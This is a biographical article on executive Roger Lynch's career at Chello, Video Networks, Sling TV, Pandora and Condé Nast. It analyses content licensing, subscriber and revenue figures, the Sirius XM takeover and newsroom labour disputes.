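# Roger Lynch: a career from Sling TV and Pandora to Condé Nast

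## Early career and the launch of Sling TV

Roger Lynch (born 1962) is an American executive who has led six companies in broadband, television, music, publishing and toys. He is best known as the first global chief executive of Condé Nast, the owner of *Vogue* and *The New Yorker*. He held that job from April 2019 until autumn 2026, when the toymaker Mattel, where he was a board member, chose him to succeed Ynon Kreiz (Kanatt, 2026, *Mattel taps Condé Nast’s Lynch as CEO Kreiz, who led brand revival*).

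In January 2024 Lynch told a US Senate subcommittee that AI companies must license the journalism they use, and he became one of the publishing industry's best-known voices on the subject. He had worked on both sides of licensing deals, first at Sling TV and Pandora, which paid for television channels and songs, and then at Condé Nast, which had its own articles and photographs to license.

A content licence is permission from a rights owner to use a work on agreed terms, usually for payment. The owner keeps the copyright, and the licence covers only the uses set out in a written agreement, which specifies the work, medium, countries, duration and price. A company that has paid to transmit a sports channel by satellite may therefore have no right to stream it over the internet, and much of Lynch's work at Sling TV went into getting internet rights.

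| Years | Company | Business | Lynch's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2001 | Chello Broadband, Amsterdam | Internet access over cable-television lines | President and chief executive |
| 2002–2009 | Video Networks, Britain | Films and television over telephone lines | Chairman and chief executive |
| 2012–2017 | Sling TV, United States (at its parent, Dish, from 2009) | Internet television | First chief executive |
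| 2017–2019 | Pandora, United States | Music streaming | President and chief executive |
| 2019–2026 | Condé Nast, worldwide | Magazines and digital publishing | First global chief executive |
| From 2026 | Mattel, United States | Toys | Chairman and chief executive |

### Broadband in Amsterdam, television in London

Lynch earned a physics degree from the University of Southern California in 1985. He helped pay for college by working at Hughes Aircraft, an aerospace and defence company, according to Bell in *From Paperboy to Publishing Powerhouse*. He earned an MBA from Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business in 1995, then worked at Morgan Stanley as an investment banker specialising in technology.

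In 1999 Lynch became president and chief executive of Chello Broadband, a division of the cable operator United Pan-Europe Communications (UPC) that sold always-on internet access for a flat monthly fee. Chello had about 106,500 subscribers that December, nine months after its launch, according to Internet News' *Chello’s Growth Spurts After March Launch*. UPC planned to sell shares in Chello, but in July 2000 it cancelled the offering in favour of a merger with the international arm of Excite@Home, an American broadband company. Lynch was to be chief executive of the combined business, according to Internet News' *Merger Creates Monster Broadband Firm*. The partners abandoned the merger in December over what *Excite Chello Deal Is Off* (Lewell, 2000) called "difficult business issues".

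UPC then folded Chello into a new division under another manager, and Tech Monitor quoted Lynch as the "departing CEO". Chello had 340,000 subscribers by then. It kept growing after he left, to more than 700,000 homes in nine countries by the time Telecompaper published *chello broadband launches chello plus and chello light*. Neither the share offering nor the merger went ahead.

Video Networks was in much worse shape. Simon Hochhauser had founded it in 1992, according to Screen Daily, and its HomeChoice service sent films on demand down telephone lines to television sets in London. The Independent reported that investors had put in £250m and HomeChoice had 12,000 subscribers when the company called Lynch in to rescue it, and that each new subscriber added to the losses. Lynch said the business "really shouldn't have existed". In 2002, the year he arrived, HomeChoice lost £162.5m on sales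 of £3.1m, according to another article in The Independent.

By 2003 HomeChoice also carried most of the channels on Freeview, Britain's free digital broadcast service, according to the Science Museum Group's *Video Networks Limited (HomeChoice) set top box, 2000-2006*. Converge Digest reported that HomeChoice had 45,000 customers and annual sales of about £18m when the internet provider Tiscali bought it in August 2006. Tiscali paid with a stake in its own business, and The Register's *Tiscali bets a bundle on Homechoice* (2006) valued the deal at roughly £100m. The Independent had called Lynch's rescue of HomeChoice "close to a miracle". That was probably true of its survival, but the price was less than half of what investors had spent before he arrived. The HomeChoice name disappeared with the sale, and the service eventually became TalkTalk TV.

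Lynch later spoke loosely of starting these businesses. He joined Video Networks ten years after its founding, and UPC created Chello, though Lynch was running it in its launch year. The description fits Sling TV best. Condé Nast's announcement, published as InPublishing's *Condé Nast appoints Global CEO*, called him Sling TV's "founding CEO". That seems fair, although another company commissioned, owned and paid for Sling.

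### Dish and the households without a dish

Dish Network was one of the two big American satellite television providers. Lynch joined in November 2009 as executive vice president for advanced technologies, and in July 2012 became chief executive of the subsidiary that would launch Sling, according to Dish's *10-K* for 2014, its annual report to the US securities regulator. Charlie Ergen, Dish's chairman, had hired him to create a "next-generation TV service", Lynch told International Business Times in 2015. Ergen already worried that traditional pay television would stop growing and then shrink.

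By 2014 Dish was slowly losing subscribers. It ended the year with 13.978 million, down from 14.057 million a year before, according to Satellite Markets' *DISH Network Reports Increased Revenues in 2014* (2015). Cancellations were only part of the problem. Lynch told Arbel, of the Associated Press, that about 21 million American homes had no pay television. Of those, 16 million had never had it, and 5 million were "cord-cutters" who had subscribed and left.

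Lynch's explanation, in Tuck School of Business' *Roger Lynch*, a spring 2015 interview, was that the average bill was over $90 a month and that Netflix and piracy offered alternatives. He thought the way companies sold the product mattered most. A new satellite customer had to sign a two-year contract and wait for an installer to run wires through the house, while the same person could use a Spotify subscription anywhere on a phone.

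Dish bought Move Networks about four years before Sling TV's launch and used its technology to build DishWorld, an internet service offering foreign channels. Lynch described DishWorld as "a test bed for Sling TV" in FierceCable's *Sling TV CEO Roger Lynch on changing programmers' minds, targeted ads*. DishWorld also gave him a separate staff, with its own marketing and call centres, whose work did not have to wait behind that of the satellite business.

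### Twelve channels instead of 150

American pay television depends on carriage agreements, contracts that let a distributor carry a programmer's channels for a fee. Programmers, such as Disney and Turner, own the channels. For decades, programmers and distributors had sold channels in large packages, so a household that wanted one sports channel also paid for dozens it never watched. The arrangement was very profitable for both.

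Sling TV was designed to cost less than cable by leaving out most of the channels. According to trade-association figures in Next TV's *Dish Unveils Sling TV*, an average cable package cost about $75 for roughly 150 channels, or 50 cents a channel. Sling would charge $20 for about 12 channels, which was more per channel ($1.67) but made the total bill nearly three-quarters lower. Subscribers could add a small group of sports, children's or news channels for about $5 more a month. Lynch set the $20 price close to what young viewers already paid for services like Netflix.

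The rest of the saving came from delivering the service over customers' own broadband connections to their own phones, computers or streaming boxes, so Sling had no dish to install and no equipment to lend. In Streaming Media's *Sling TV Says Targeted Ads Are Key to OTT Bundles*, Lynch put the cost of winning a traditional pay-television customer at around $850 and said that internet television had almost no such cost. But subscribers could leave whenever they liked, and the margin on a $20 package was very thin. Lynch expected advertising aimed at individual viewers to make up the difference.

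The service could not work under the old carriage agreements, so Lynch and Ergen began visiting programmers around 2011. They found them interested but sceptical. Many could not put their own channels online because they had licensed programmes for cable and satellite only. Others had signed long contracts with cable companies that restricted what they could license to an internet service. Lynch called those restrictions "very anti-competitive" and said they were the reason some programmers were missing from Sling. While Comcast was trying to buy Time Warner Cable, Dish argued to regulators that the merged company could press programmers to withhold online rights.

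Lynch told Arbel that programmers also feared a cheap alternative would lead people to cancel the large package. A full-price subscriber who moved to Sling would stop paying for every channel that Sling left out. Programmers would have been happier to license the whole package for the internet, and Lynch said Dish could have made deals much earlier on those terms. But that bundle would have cost $60 or $70, and he thought it would be useless for reaching young people.

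Disney broke the deadlock in March 2014, when it granted Dish internet rights to ESPN, ESPN2, ABC, ABC Family and the Disney Channel as part of a settlement renewing their satellite agreement. Lynch most wanted ESPN, the dominant sports network. He said its managers shared Dish's concern that pay television was not growing as new households formed. Agreements with Scripps, A+E and Turner followed, and Lynch told FierceCable that Disney's example had made those conversations easier. He had an obvious interest in saying that programmers were changing their minds, but Next TV also reported that Disney's later deals, notably with Dish's rival DirecTV, included internet rights.

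Dish's agreements with programmers may have limited how many customers the service could have. Jeff Bewkes, then head of Turner's parent Time Warner, said in May 2014 that he believed the cap was between 2 million and 5 million. Dish would not discuss the terms. When asked about a 2 million limit, Lynch said only that programmers wanted to know how to grow faster. A cap would help explain why the programmers agreed, since it would have let them try the small package without much risk to the large one.

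### Launch and early failures

Dish had hoped to launch the service in summer 2014, but rights problems delayed it. Lynch presented Sling TV at the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas on January 5, 2015, and it launched nationwide on February 9, according to Sling TV (2015). The first package had ESPN, ESPN2, TNT, TBS, CNN, Food Network, HGTV, Travel Channel, Cartoon Network, Adult Swim, ABC Family and the Disney Channel. It had none of the big broadcast networks, and customers could watch on only one device at a time. The price stayed at $20 while the package grew to more than 20 channels, according to Cablefax's *Roger Lynch*.

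On April 4, 2015, many viewers lost the stream of the college basketball semi-finals. Sling apologised and blamed "extreme sign-ups and streaming", according to Next TV's *Sling TV Struggles During Final Four*. Lynch said the fault affected only about 1,000 users (GeekWire, 2015). That is hard to reconcile with FierceCable's *Inside Sling TV's March Madness meltdown*, which described "wide-reaching failures" and quoted a Turner executive saying that her team had not known for several hours that the stream was down. CIO's *Sling TV apologizes after botching another big streaming event* listed further trouble during *Game of Thrones*, *Pretty Little Liars* and the first episode of *Fear the Walking Dead*, and concluded that customers had reason to doubt the service during major events.

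People have often called Sling the first of its kind, but whether it was depends on how narrowly one defines the kind. It was not the first live television over broadband. HomeChoice had carried live channels under Lynch's management in 2003, and a June 2006 informitv headline gave that title to Britain's Channel 4. Careful reports at the time made narrower claims. Reuters (2015) called Sling "the first from a distributor". Healey (2015), in *Dish unveils its slimmer, cheaper online TV service at CES*, wrote that no major company had previously offered a multichannel service without its own distribution system. Healey's claim holds up, because HomeChoice needed its own box and equipment in telephone exchanges, and Channel 4 was streaming its own programmes. Sling's licences were therefore at least as new as its technology.

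### What Sling did for Dish

Dish did not publish Sling's subscriber numbers while Lynch was there. Press estimates put it at 100,000 sign-ups in March 2015 and about 250,000 paying subscribers some months later. The official figures came only in early 2018, in DISH Network's *Form 10-K* for 2017:

| Year | Sling, net change | Satellite, net change | Dish in total | Sling subscribers at year end |
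|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | +526,000 | −607,000 | −81,000 | 623,000 |
| 2016 | +878,000 | −1,270,000 | −392,000 | 1,501,000 |
| 2017 | +711,000 | −995,000 | −284,000 | 2,212,000 |

(Sling's total for 2015 is larger than its gain for that year. Dish must have started with about 97,000 internet subscribers, presumably DishWorld's.)

Over the three years, Sling gained 2.1 million subscribers and the satellite service lost 2.9 million, so Sling replaced roughly three of every four lost subscribers by number. Sling's growth brought Dish favorable headlines in some quarters, and Reuters' *Sling TV Is Really Helping Dish Network Add Subscribers* (2017) credited it with an unexpected subscriber gain at the end of 2016. Dish still lost subscribers in every full year.

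Sling customers paid far less than the satellite customers they replaced. Dish's average monthly revenue per subscriber fell from $88.66 in 2016 to $86.43 in 2017, which the company attributed mainly to Sling's growing share of subscribers and to satellite customers choosing cheaper packages. Its revenue from subscribers fell by $774m that year. Sling's customers also came and went. "A lot of people churn off," Ergen said of internet television in Next TV's *Tracking Sling TV*, blaming free offers that let viewers move from one service to the next.

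It is less clear whether Sling caused some of the satellite losses it was offsetting. Joe Clayton, Dish's chief executive at the launch, had expected little or no "cannibalization" of the satellite business, and Lynch said in 2015 that the two services hardly competed for the same people. Satellite losses doubled in 2016, the year Sling launched Sling Blue, a package that allowed several streams at once. Dish attributed the increase to being choosier about whom it signed up and less willing to give discounts to customers who threatened to leave. Both explanations could be true, and Dish never reported how many Sling subscribers had come from its satellite service.

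By 2017 Sling was competing with PlayStation Vue, YouTube TV, Hulu and DirecTV Now, which also sold live channels over the internet, but it was still the largest. The measurement firm comScore estimated in April that Sling had more than 2 million of the 3.1 million homes with such a service, according to Baumgartner, in *Slinging Away From the Pack*. Dish's own later figures imply that it had about 1.7 million at the end of March. On August 3 Dish reported a net loss of 196,000 subscribers for the second quarter, including Sling's gains, according to Reuters' *Dish Continues to Lose Subscribers in the Wake of Cord Cutters* (2017). Eleven days later Fortune reported that Lynch was the new chief executive of Pandora.

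## Pandora, 2017 to 2019

Pandora was an American internet radio service. A listener named a song or an artist, and Pandora played similar music with advertisements in between. Its musicologists analysed hundreds of attributes of each recording, and its software used their analysis to choose the next song. In June 2017 it had 76.0 million active users, about 2 million fewer than a year earlier (Pandora, 2017). Only 4.86 million people paid for a subscription.

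Pandora was late to offer the kind of subscription most people wanted, which let them play any song they chose. Its version, Pandora Premium, became available across the United States in April 2017. Spotify had sold this kind of subscription there since 2011 and Apple since 2015. Spotify was also much larger, with 207 million users worldwide at the end of 2018, 96 million of them paying, according to Hits Daily Double (2019).

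Tim Westergren, Pandora's co-founder and chief executive, left in June 2017 along with the president and the head of marketing, according to Fortune's *Former Sling TV Boss Roger Lynch Named Pandora’s New CEO* (2017). Earlier that month the satellite radio company Sirius XM had agreed to invest $480m in return for three board seats and the right to pick the chairman. Pandora had also agreed to sell Ticketfly, its ticketing business, for $200m, and it was closing its service in Australia and New Zealand. Its net loss for the quarter was $275m, though nearly half came from writing down the value of Ticketfly.

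Other people had already made some of the hardest decisions when Lynch arrived from Sling TV on September 18. Pandora had about $500m in cash, and its most likely buyer had seats on the board.

### How Pandora paid for music

Pandora had to pay for two copyrights in each song it streamed. One covers the recording and usually belongs to a record company. The other covers the words and music and belongs to the songwriter or a music publisher.

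Radio-style services can play recordings under a statutory licence, which the law grants, instead of negotiating with each owner. The Copyright Royalty Board, a public panel of three judges, sets the rate. For 2016 to 2020 the rate was $0.0017 a play on free services and $0.0022 on subscription services. A record company cannot refuse, but the service has to work like radio. Pandora said that under this licence it could not offer recordings on demand or offline, or let listeners replay them or skip extra songs.

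A service that wants to offer those things must negotiate a direct licence with each record company. Pandora's direct licences set a fee per play, a share of revenue or a minimum payment per subscriber. Some also guaranteed the record company a minimum sum, part of it paid in advance. By 2017 these deals covered most of the recordings Pandora streamed, even on the free service. Royalties on a thousand hours of free listening rose from $30.65 to $35.84 in a year, mainly because the new licences cost more than the statutory rate.

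Direct licences also gave record companies some influence over Pandora's future. When Sirius XM later set out its purchase of the company for shareholders, in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-4 Registration Statement* (2018), it warned that some rights owners could end their agreements or charge more because of the change of ownership.

Songwriters mostly collect their money through societies such as ASCAP and BMI. Each society represents a very large number of songwriters and publishers, licenses the public performance of all their songs, and divides the fees among them. ASCAP and BMI have operated since 1941 under consent decrees, which are antitrust settlements with the US Justice Department. The decrees require them to license any service that asks, and a federal court sets a reasonable fee if the two sides cannot agree. The decrees do not apply to two smaller societies, SESAC and Global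 Music Rights.

On its free service, Pandora paid songwriters and publishers a pool equal to 20% of what it paid for recordings. On its subscriptions it paid the rate for a second statutory licence, which covers the reproduction of songs. For on-demand streaming that was 10.5% of the service's revenue, subject to minimum payments, according to Pandora in a filing with the Copyright Royalty Board. (Lynch would later hold up music licensing as a model for AI companies.)

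In the second quarter of 2017, advertisers paid Pandora $66.15 per thousand hours of free listening, of which $35.84 went to royalties. The remaining $30.31 had to cover computers, engineers, managers, and sales and marketing, which alone cost 39% of Pandora's total revenue. More listening did not necessarily help, because Pandora owed royalties on each additional hour whether or not it could sell advertisements for it. Pandora was limiting free listening at the time, and it gave this as one reason its advertising revenue per hour had risen.

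### What Lynch changed

Early in 2018 Lynch cut jobs and other costs to save about $45m a year, which he put back into the business instead of using it to reduce losses. In its results for 2017, Pandora (2018) said it would spend the money on advertising technology, podcasts and other non-music programmes, connections to more devices, and marketing technology. It planned to move existing staff into those areas and hire others.

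Pandora took its largest step in advertising in May 2018, when it bought AdsWizz, which makes software that automates the buying and placing of audio advertisements. Pandora later opened a marketplace where advertisers could buy its audio slots that way. AdsWizz also served other companies. The streaming service SoundCloud agreed to use the software worldwide and to make Pandora the only seller of its US advertising from 2019. Selling ads for SoundCloud suited Pandora because SoundCloud had to license its own music.

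Lynch's most original product was Premium Access, which Pandora launched at the end of 2017. Free listeners could watch a short video advertisement and then search for music and play it on demand for a while. Pandora could offer this only because it had direct licences. It earned money from the advertisements and let listeners try the paid service. Lynch said that early users came back more often and that more of them, especially the younger ones, went on to subscribe, according to Hits Daily Double's *Pandora Revenue Up 6% in 2017* (2018). Pandora (2018) reported with its third-quarter results that more than 32 million people had tried Premium Access by autumn 2018. That figure includes everyone who had ever used it, so it does not show how many people used it regularly.

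Meanwhile, Premium raised the average monthly payment per subscriber from $5.34 in 2017 to $6.53 in 2018, according to *PF Combined Results*, a set of quarterly figures that Sirius XM published after it bought Pandora. But royalties per subscriber rose at about the same rate, from $3.63 to $4.47. In both years, rights owners received about 68 cents of every dollar from subscriptions, the part of the business Lynch was expanding, compared with 53 or 54 cents of every advertising dollar on the free service.

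Pandora's royalties per subscriber fell from $4.78 a month in the second quarter of 2018 to $4.03 in the fourth. In between, the company reported "progress with label renewals", so better terms from the record companies probably explain much of the fall.

### The sale to Sirius XM

Sirius XM had offered $15 a share for Pandora in March 2016, before it became an investor. In spring 2018, it started asking again about buying the company. Pandora's directors were reluctant at first because they thought Lynch's changes were only starting to show results. One of them, Michael Lynton, told Sirius XM that Pandora would do better to wait at least a year.

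Lynch took part in the bargaining, although Pandora's bankers and other directors did most of it. On July 19 James Meyer, the chief executive of Sirius XM, suggested a price of $9 a share to Lynch, who replied that the board was unlikely to negotiate unless the price was well above $10. Lynch also asked for a "go-shop" clause, which would let Pandora look for a better offer after signing. Over the next six weeks Sirius XM raised its price to $9.25, then $9.75, then $9.80. On September 23 the two sides settled on 1.44 Sirius XM shares for each Pandora share, worth $10.05 at the latest market price, and agreed to include the go-shop clause.

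Pandora's representatives approached 40 possible buyers in 30 days under the clause, but none expressed interest. That makes it hard to argue that the board sold too cheaply in 2018, though shareholders had reason to regret the $15 offer.

The all-share deal valued Pandora at about $3.5 billion. Panchadar and Sharma (2018), in *SiriusXM to buy Pandora in $3.5 billion streaming push*, described it as an attempt to get big enough to compete with Spotify and Apple Music. Sirius XM was strong in cars and weak on phones, where Pandora had most of its audience. Pandora's directors wanted a larger owner with more money. They still had confidence in Lynch's plan, according to Sirius XM, but weighed it against the cost of competing alone.

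Sirius XM completed its purchase of Pandora on February 1, 2019 (Sirius XM, 2019). Lynch left Pandora after less than a year and a half in charge and started at Condé Nast in April.

### The official biography and the accounts

Lynch's later biographies present Pandora as a quick turnaround. According to Tuck School's *Roger Lynch T’95*, which dates from his time at Condé Nast, Pandora doubled its revenue growth rate in 2018 and increased subscription revenue by nearly 50%. "As a result", its share price rose 68%. The accounts give a more mixed picture:

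| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, without businesses sold or closed | $1,384m | $1,570m |
| Gross margin (share of revenue left after royalties and other direct costs) | 31% | 31% |
| Active users at year end | 74.7m | 69.4m |
| Hours of free listening | 16.3bn | 14.8bn |
| Advertising revenue per thousand free hours | $65.54 | $71.60 |
| Subscribers paying for themselves at year end | 5.48m | 5.91m |
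| Promotional subscribers at year end | none | 0.76m |

Excluding Ticketfly, Australia and New Zealand, Pandora's revenue grew 13% in 2018, compared with 8% in 2017, an increase of about two-thirds in the growth rate. The rate doubled only if the 13% is compared with the 6% Pandora reported for 2017, which included those businesses. Some of the 2018 growth also came from AdsWizz, which Pandora did not own the year before.

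The claim about subscriptions holds up well. Sirius XM reported $527m of subscriber revenue at Pandora for 2019, up 10%, which implies about $479m for 2018. That is roughly 50% more than in 2017, and the increase accounts for almost nine-tenths of Pandora's growth in 2018. The growth in subscriber numbers is less impressive. Pandora announced in November 2018 that it had added 784,000 subscribers in three months, but Sirius XM's figures class nearly all of them as "paid promotional", which usually means that another company pays. Pandora had recently made such deals with T-Mobile and AT&T. Only 45,000 of these subscribers remained by September 2019. The number of people paying for themselves rose by 8% over the whole of 2018.

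Pandora made a net loss in every quarter for which it published accounts under Lynch. It lost $518.4m in 2017, most of it before he arrived. In the first nine months of 2018 it lost $287.4m, compared with $473.6m in the same months of 2017. The nine-month loss in 2017 included about $155m for write-downs, mainly of Ticketfly, and for cancelling an earlier investment deal with the private equity firm KKR. Without those items, the loss shrank by only about a tenth.

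Lynch did not stop the audience from shrinking either. Pandora lost 5.3 million active users in 2018, or 7%, and free listening fell by 9%. It earned more from each hour of listening, but the drop in hours meant that advertising revenue hardly grew. The number of users had been falling before Lynch arrived and kept falling after he left, to 63.5 million at the end of 2019. He may have slowed the decline, but these figures don't show that he did.

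The 68% rise in Pandora's share price depends heavily on the starting date. The shares cost about $8.10 on the day the company named Lynch, then lost roughly 40% of their value and began 2018 at a little under $5. A 68% rise from there brought them to about $8 by the end of the year, roughly where they had been when he was appointed.

The shares had already climbed to $9.09 on September 21, the last trading day before the takeover offer was announced, so the offer does not explain the gain. They jumped more than 11% before the market opened the following Monday, according to Associated Press' *SiriusXM buying Pandora Media in $3.5 billion deal*. From then on, their value depended on Sirius XM's share price. Pandora's board had wanted a "collar", a limit on how far the value of the offer could move, but Sirius XM refused and Pandora's managers advised the board not to insist. By the end of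 the year, the shares were worth less than before the offer.

Hopes of a takeover may still have pushed the price up earlier in the year. Sirius XM already owned a large stake, and it had said publicly in 2017 that it might propose other transactions. Investors could also see revenue growing faster. The share price reflects both, so there is no good way to tell how much of the rise was due to Lynch.

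## Condé Nast's first global chief executive, 2019 to 2026

After the sale of Pandora, Lynch was in talks with four companies, two in New York and two in Los Angeles. In May 2026, he told TBPN, a live technology talk show, that Condé Nast was the one he kept wanting to read about. It also appealed to him as a business because it had its own content and brands. Rivals could license most of the songs and channels he had sold in earlier jobs, and he expected big technology companies to dominate that business.

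Condé Nast belongs to Advance, a private company controlled by the Newhouse family. Until late 2018, the family ran it as two businesses. Bob Sauerberg led the American business, and Jonathan Newhouse had led Condé Nast International since 1990, expanding it from a Western European publisher into a group with more than 120 magazines in 32 markets. In November 2018, Jonathan and Steven Newhouse told staff that "two separate companies" no longer suited their aims, according to MediaPost's *Conde Nast Names Roger Lynch New Global CEO*. Sauerberg left, Jonathan Newhouse became chairman, and Lynch joined on April 22, 2019, to run the combined company.

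Lynch told TBPN that Condé Nast's operations in each country ran independently, shared no technology and competed with one another. Three weeks into the job he visited the Milan office, then heard from his assistant that the Milan team was upset he had not come. Condé Nast had seven offices in the city because the American, Russian and French companies, among others, each kept their own, presumably to court the same Italian fashion houses.

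Lynch thought the old structure had been a great strategy for print. A printed magazine mostly reached readers in one country, so its publisher could make decisions without interfering with editions elsewhere. Online, readers could open any edition, and each national company was paying for its own website to compete for them. Meanwhile, print advertising was shrinking. Axios' *Condé Nast to lay off 5% of staff* described "years of losing money in the digital era" before Condé Nast became profitable in 2021.

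The board wanted someone with experience in both technology and foreign markets. Steven Newhouse said Lynch would build on his predecessors' work by extending the print brands "into digital video, data and experiences". Lynch had to merge the companies and find revenue to replace print advertising.

### One company instead of many

Lynch began by replacing executives. He said that by May 2026 only Anna Wintour, the longtime editor of American *Vogue*, remained from the executive team he had inherited, and that he had made most of the changes immediately. He wanted people with international experience in place of managers who knew only the American market. He also disliked how political and internally competitive the company was, and thought the quickest way to change a culture was to change the people.

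In December 2020 Lynch made Wintour global chief content officer, in charge of every title except *The New Yorker*. *GQ*, *Wired*, *Architectural Digest* and *Condé Nast Traveller* got global editorial directors, who could commission a story or photo shoot once and offer it to every country's edition. *Vanity Fair* did not get its first until June 2025, when Wintour chose Mark Guiducci, according to Axios' *Condé Nast prepared for Wintour to go, but she's not leaving yet*.

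Jonathan Newhouse had launched editions of *Vogue*, the company's largest brand, in countries including China, Russia, Japan, Poland, Greece and South Korea, and each had an editor-in-chief with wide freedom. Under the new structure, the national editions answered to Wintour, and a "head of editorial content" replaced the editor-in-chief in one country after another. The editors of the German, Spanish and French editions all left in 2020 or 2021.

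The American edition came last. Wintour gave up its day-to-day management in June 2025, and Chloe Malle became head of editorial content that September, according to WYSU's *Vogue promotes Chloe Malle to top editor spot* (2025). Malle had the same title as her counterparts abroad and, like them, reported to Wintour, who kept her global post. Axios described Malle and Guiducci as loyalists whose promotions strengthened Wintour's influence. Lynch had removed the national fiefdoms, but the new arrangement depended heavily on Wintour, who had been at the company long before him. He said the company had been planning for her departure for years and that she was "not leaving anytime soon".

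The clearest benefit was in promotion. The Met Gala, which Wintour has run for decades, is an annual fundraising party for the Metropolitan Museum's Costume Institute. Lynch said it was well known in America and in the fashion business in 2019, and became a worldwide event once every brand in every country promoted the same livestream.

### Selling to readers as well as advertisers

With the merger under way, Lynch tried to make Condé Nast less dependent on advertising. In November 2023 he told staff the company planned to double its consumer revenue over the next five years. He named subscriptions and online shopping as areas where the company had more control over its relationship with its audience. He was also preparing for a fall in visits from search engines.

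Subscriptions were the largest part of the plan. Lynch told TBPN that Condé Nast had raised prices "fairly materially" and expected more people to cancel each time, but that retention had improved every year. He said *The New Yorker* gained subscribers when it published long investigations, which take months of reporting and a large team of fact-checkers. *Wired* quickly added digital subscribers with aggressive coverage of the Trump administration and the technology industry, according to Semafor's *Condé Nast CEO says no plans to shut more magazine brands* (2026). Some prominent people in Silicon Valley disliked that coverage, but Lynch said he was comfortable with it because the Newhouses never interfered, which left him free to appoint editors and let them work.

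Condé Nast held fewer events than in 2019 and put more money and attention into a few, including the Met Gala and the *Vanity Fair* Oscar party. Lynch reported 3.1 billion video views in the week after the 2026 Met Gala, about 60% more than the year before. Sponsors pay for attention on that scale, but views do not always produce revenue. In 2023 Lynch had told staff that short videos on social media were drawing large audiences but that publishers had not yet found a way to make money from them.

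In online shopping, Condé Nast preferred to sell other companies' products. Its most ambitious project, announced in September 2025, was Vette, which would let fashion influencers open their own online shops stocked through Condé Nast's contacts with luxury brands. "How big could it be? Don't know," Lynch said at the time. Vette had not launched when he spoke to TBPN eight months later.

### Profits on the company's word

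Condé Nast publishes no full accounts, so most of what the public knows about its finances comes from Lynch. Axios reported that it brought in less than $2 billion a year in 2023. In a February 2026 memo, quoted in MediaPost's *Conde Nast Digs In*, Lynch said the company had ended 2025 with "revenue growth and a fourth year of profit growth since 2020". He gave no dollar amounts, but did give growth rates for parts of the business:

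| Source of revenue | Growth in 2025, according to Lynch |
|---|---|
| Major events | 40% |
| Digital subscriptions | 29% |
| Online shopping | 13% |
| All subscriptions, print and digital | 10% |
| Branded content (articles and videos made for advertisers) | 9% |

Five full years had passed since 2020, so "a fourth year" of profit growth meant that profit must have failed to grow in one of them, and Lynch did not say which. The comparison also starts in the first year of the pandemic, when advertisers were spending little, so a company could report several years of growth and still be making only a small profit. Lynch had said in 2023 that he would rather reinvest than aim for large margins.

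Digital subscription revenue grew 29% in 2025, but total subscription revenue grew only 10%. If digital already made up more than about a third of subscription revenue, print subscription revenue must have shrunk. At 10% a year, revenue would take a little over seven years to double, not five. The 2025 results alone did not put Condé Nast clearly on course for the 2023 target, but the company could still have reached it, since the faster-growing digital part would make up more of the total each year, and Lynch may have meant the target to include shopping or events.

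Lynch also said that *Vogue* had increased its revenue and profit in every year of his tenure. The claim is remarkable because it would include 2020, and nobody outside the company can check it.

The claim that the company returned to profit is better supported. Lynch repeated it for years to staff, who had good reason to challenge it when he cut jobs, but the disputes that followed were mostly about how he made the cuts. It is harder to say how much the merger contributed, because advertising recovered across the industry in 2021 and Condé Nast had also become smaller.

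The seven largest brands brought in 85% of revenue, according to the same memo. Lynch said Condé Nast had "20-something" brands, so the others brought in about 1% each on average. *Vogue*, *Condé Nast Traveler* and *The New Yorker* grew most in 2025. Lynch told TBPN that small titles with devoted readers could also do well. He said the titles in the middle were in trouble, as they were either too broad or lacked much authority in their subject.

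### Bon Appétit, the union and the 2023 cuts

The first public crisis of Lynch's tenure was at *Bon Appétit*, a food magazine with a popular series of cooking videos. In June 2020 its editor-in-chief, Adam Rapoport, resigned on the day that an old photograph of him in a costume caricaturing Puerto Ricans circulated online. Sohla El-Waylly, an assistant editor who often appeared in the videos, said that the company paid white colleagues for appearing but not people of colour. Condé Nast denied this. Two months later El-Waylly and two other presenters, Priya Krishna and Rick Martinez, stopped appearing in the videos after pay negotiations failed.

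The complaints soon spread beyond one magazine. Wintour apologised to *Vogue* staff that month for not giving enough room to Black employees and for publishing hurtful material. Lynch promoted her to the global job six months later. The promotion gave more power to the executive most closely associated with the culture he was trying to break up, which he considered political and territorial.

In March 2022 staff at *Vanity Fair*, *Allure*, *Architectural Digest*, *Bon Appétit* and other titles announced they were forming a union. About 80% of eligible employees signed up, and Condé Nast recognised the union that September without requiring a vote. *The New Yorker*, *Wired*, *Pitchfork* and the technology site *Ars Technica* already had unions and kept them.

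The union was still negotiating its first contract when Lynch announced on November 1, 2023 that he would cut about 5% of the workforce. That was around 270 of 5,400 people, according to TheWrap's *Condé Nast to Slash 5% of Workforce in Restructuring*. Lynch blamed pressure on digital advertising and falling traffic from social media. The cuts fell mostly on video staff, because social networks had moved to short vertical clips that earned publishers little. He also planned to give up office space, leave vacancies unfilled and delay some long-term projects.

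Condé Nast had to bargain over the terms of its planned layoffs because 94 of the people it wanted to lay off belonged to the union. The union complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles such disputes, that managers had watched and intimidated its representatives. In a second complaint, it accused the company of bargaining in bad faith by halving its severance offer after the union made a counteroffer. On January 23, 2024, the day of the Oscar nominations, union members walked out for 24 hours. The actor Anne Hathaway left a *Vanity Fair* photo shoot in support.

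The same month Lynch told senators that AI companies should pay for journalism, Condé Nast moved *Pitchfork*, its music review site, under the men's magazine *GQ*. The editor-in-chief, Puja Patel, and several other staff lost their jobs. Wintour told employees that the decision followed a review of the site's performance. Many music writers feared that *Pitchfork* would lose its independence, and some objected to putting a general music publication inside a men's magazine.

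The union and the company reached a tentative contract on May 6, 2024, hours before a strike would have put pickets outside the Met Gala. Lynch's strategy of concentrating on a few famous events had made those events effective places to protest.

*Pitchfork* survived and began selling subscriptions in early 2026. Lynch said in February of that year that it was profitable, although it brought in only about 1% of the company's revenue. This partly supports the business case but doesn't resolve the writers' worry about independence.

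### Closing the smaller titles

In November 2025 Condé Nast merged *Teen Vogue* into *Vogue*'s website and laid off much of *Teen Vogue*'s editorial staff. It then fired four employees who had protested against the layoffs, which drew further criticism from the union. Lynch pointed instead to *Vogue Business*, a trade publication whose subscriptions had risen 54% since it joined *Vogue*. The comparison is only partly useful because *Vogue Business* sells specialist news to the fashion industry, while *Teen Vogue* had a young general readership. In February 2026 Lynch announced the sale of *Them*, an LGBTQ+ title, to Equalpride, the publisher of *The Advocate* and *Out*.

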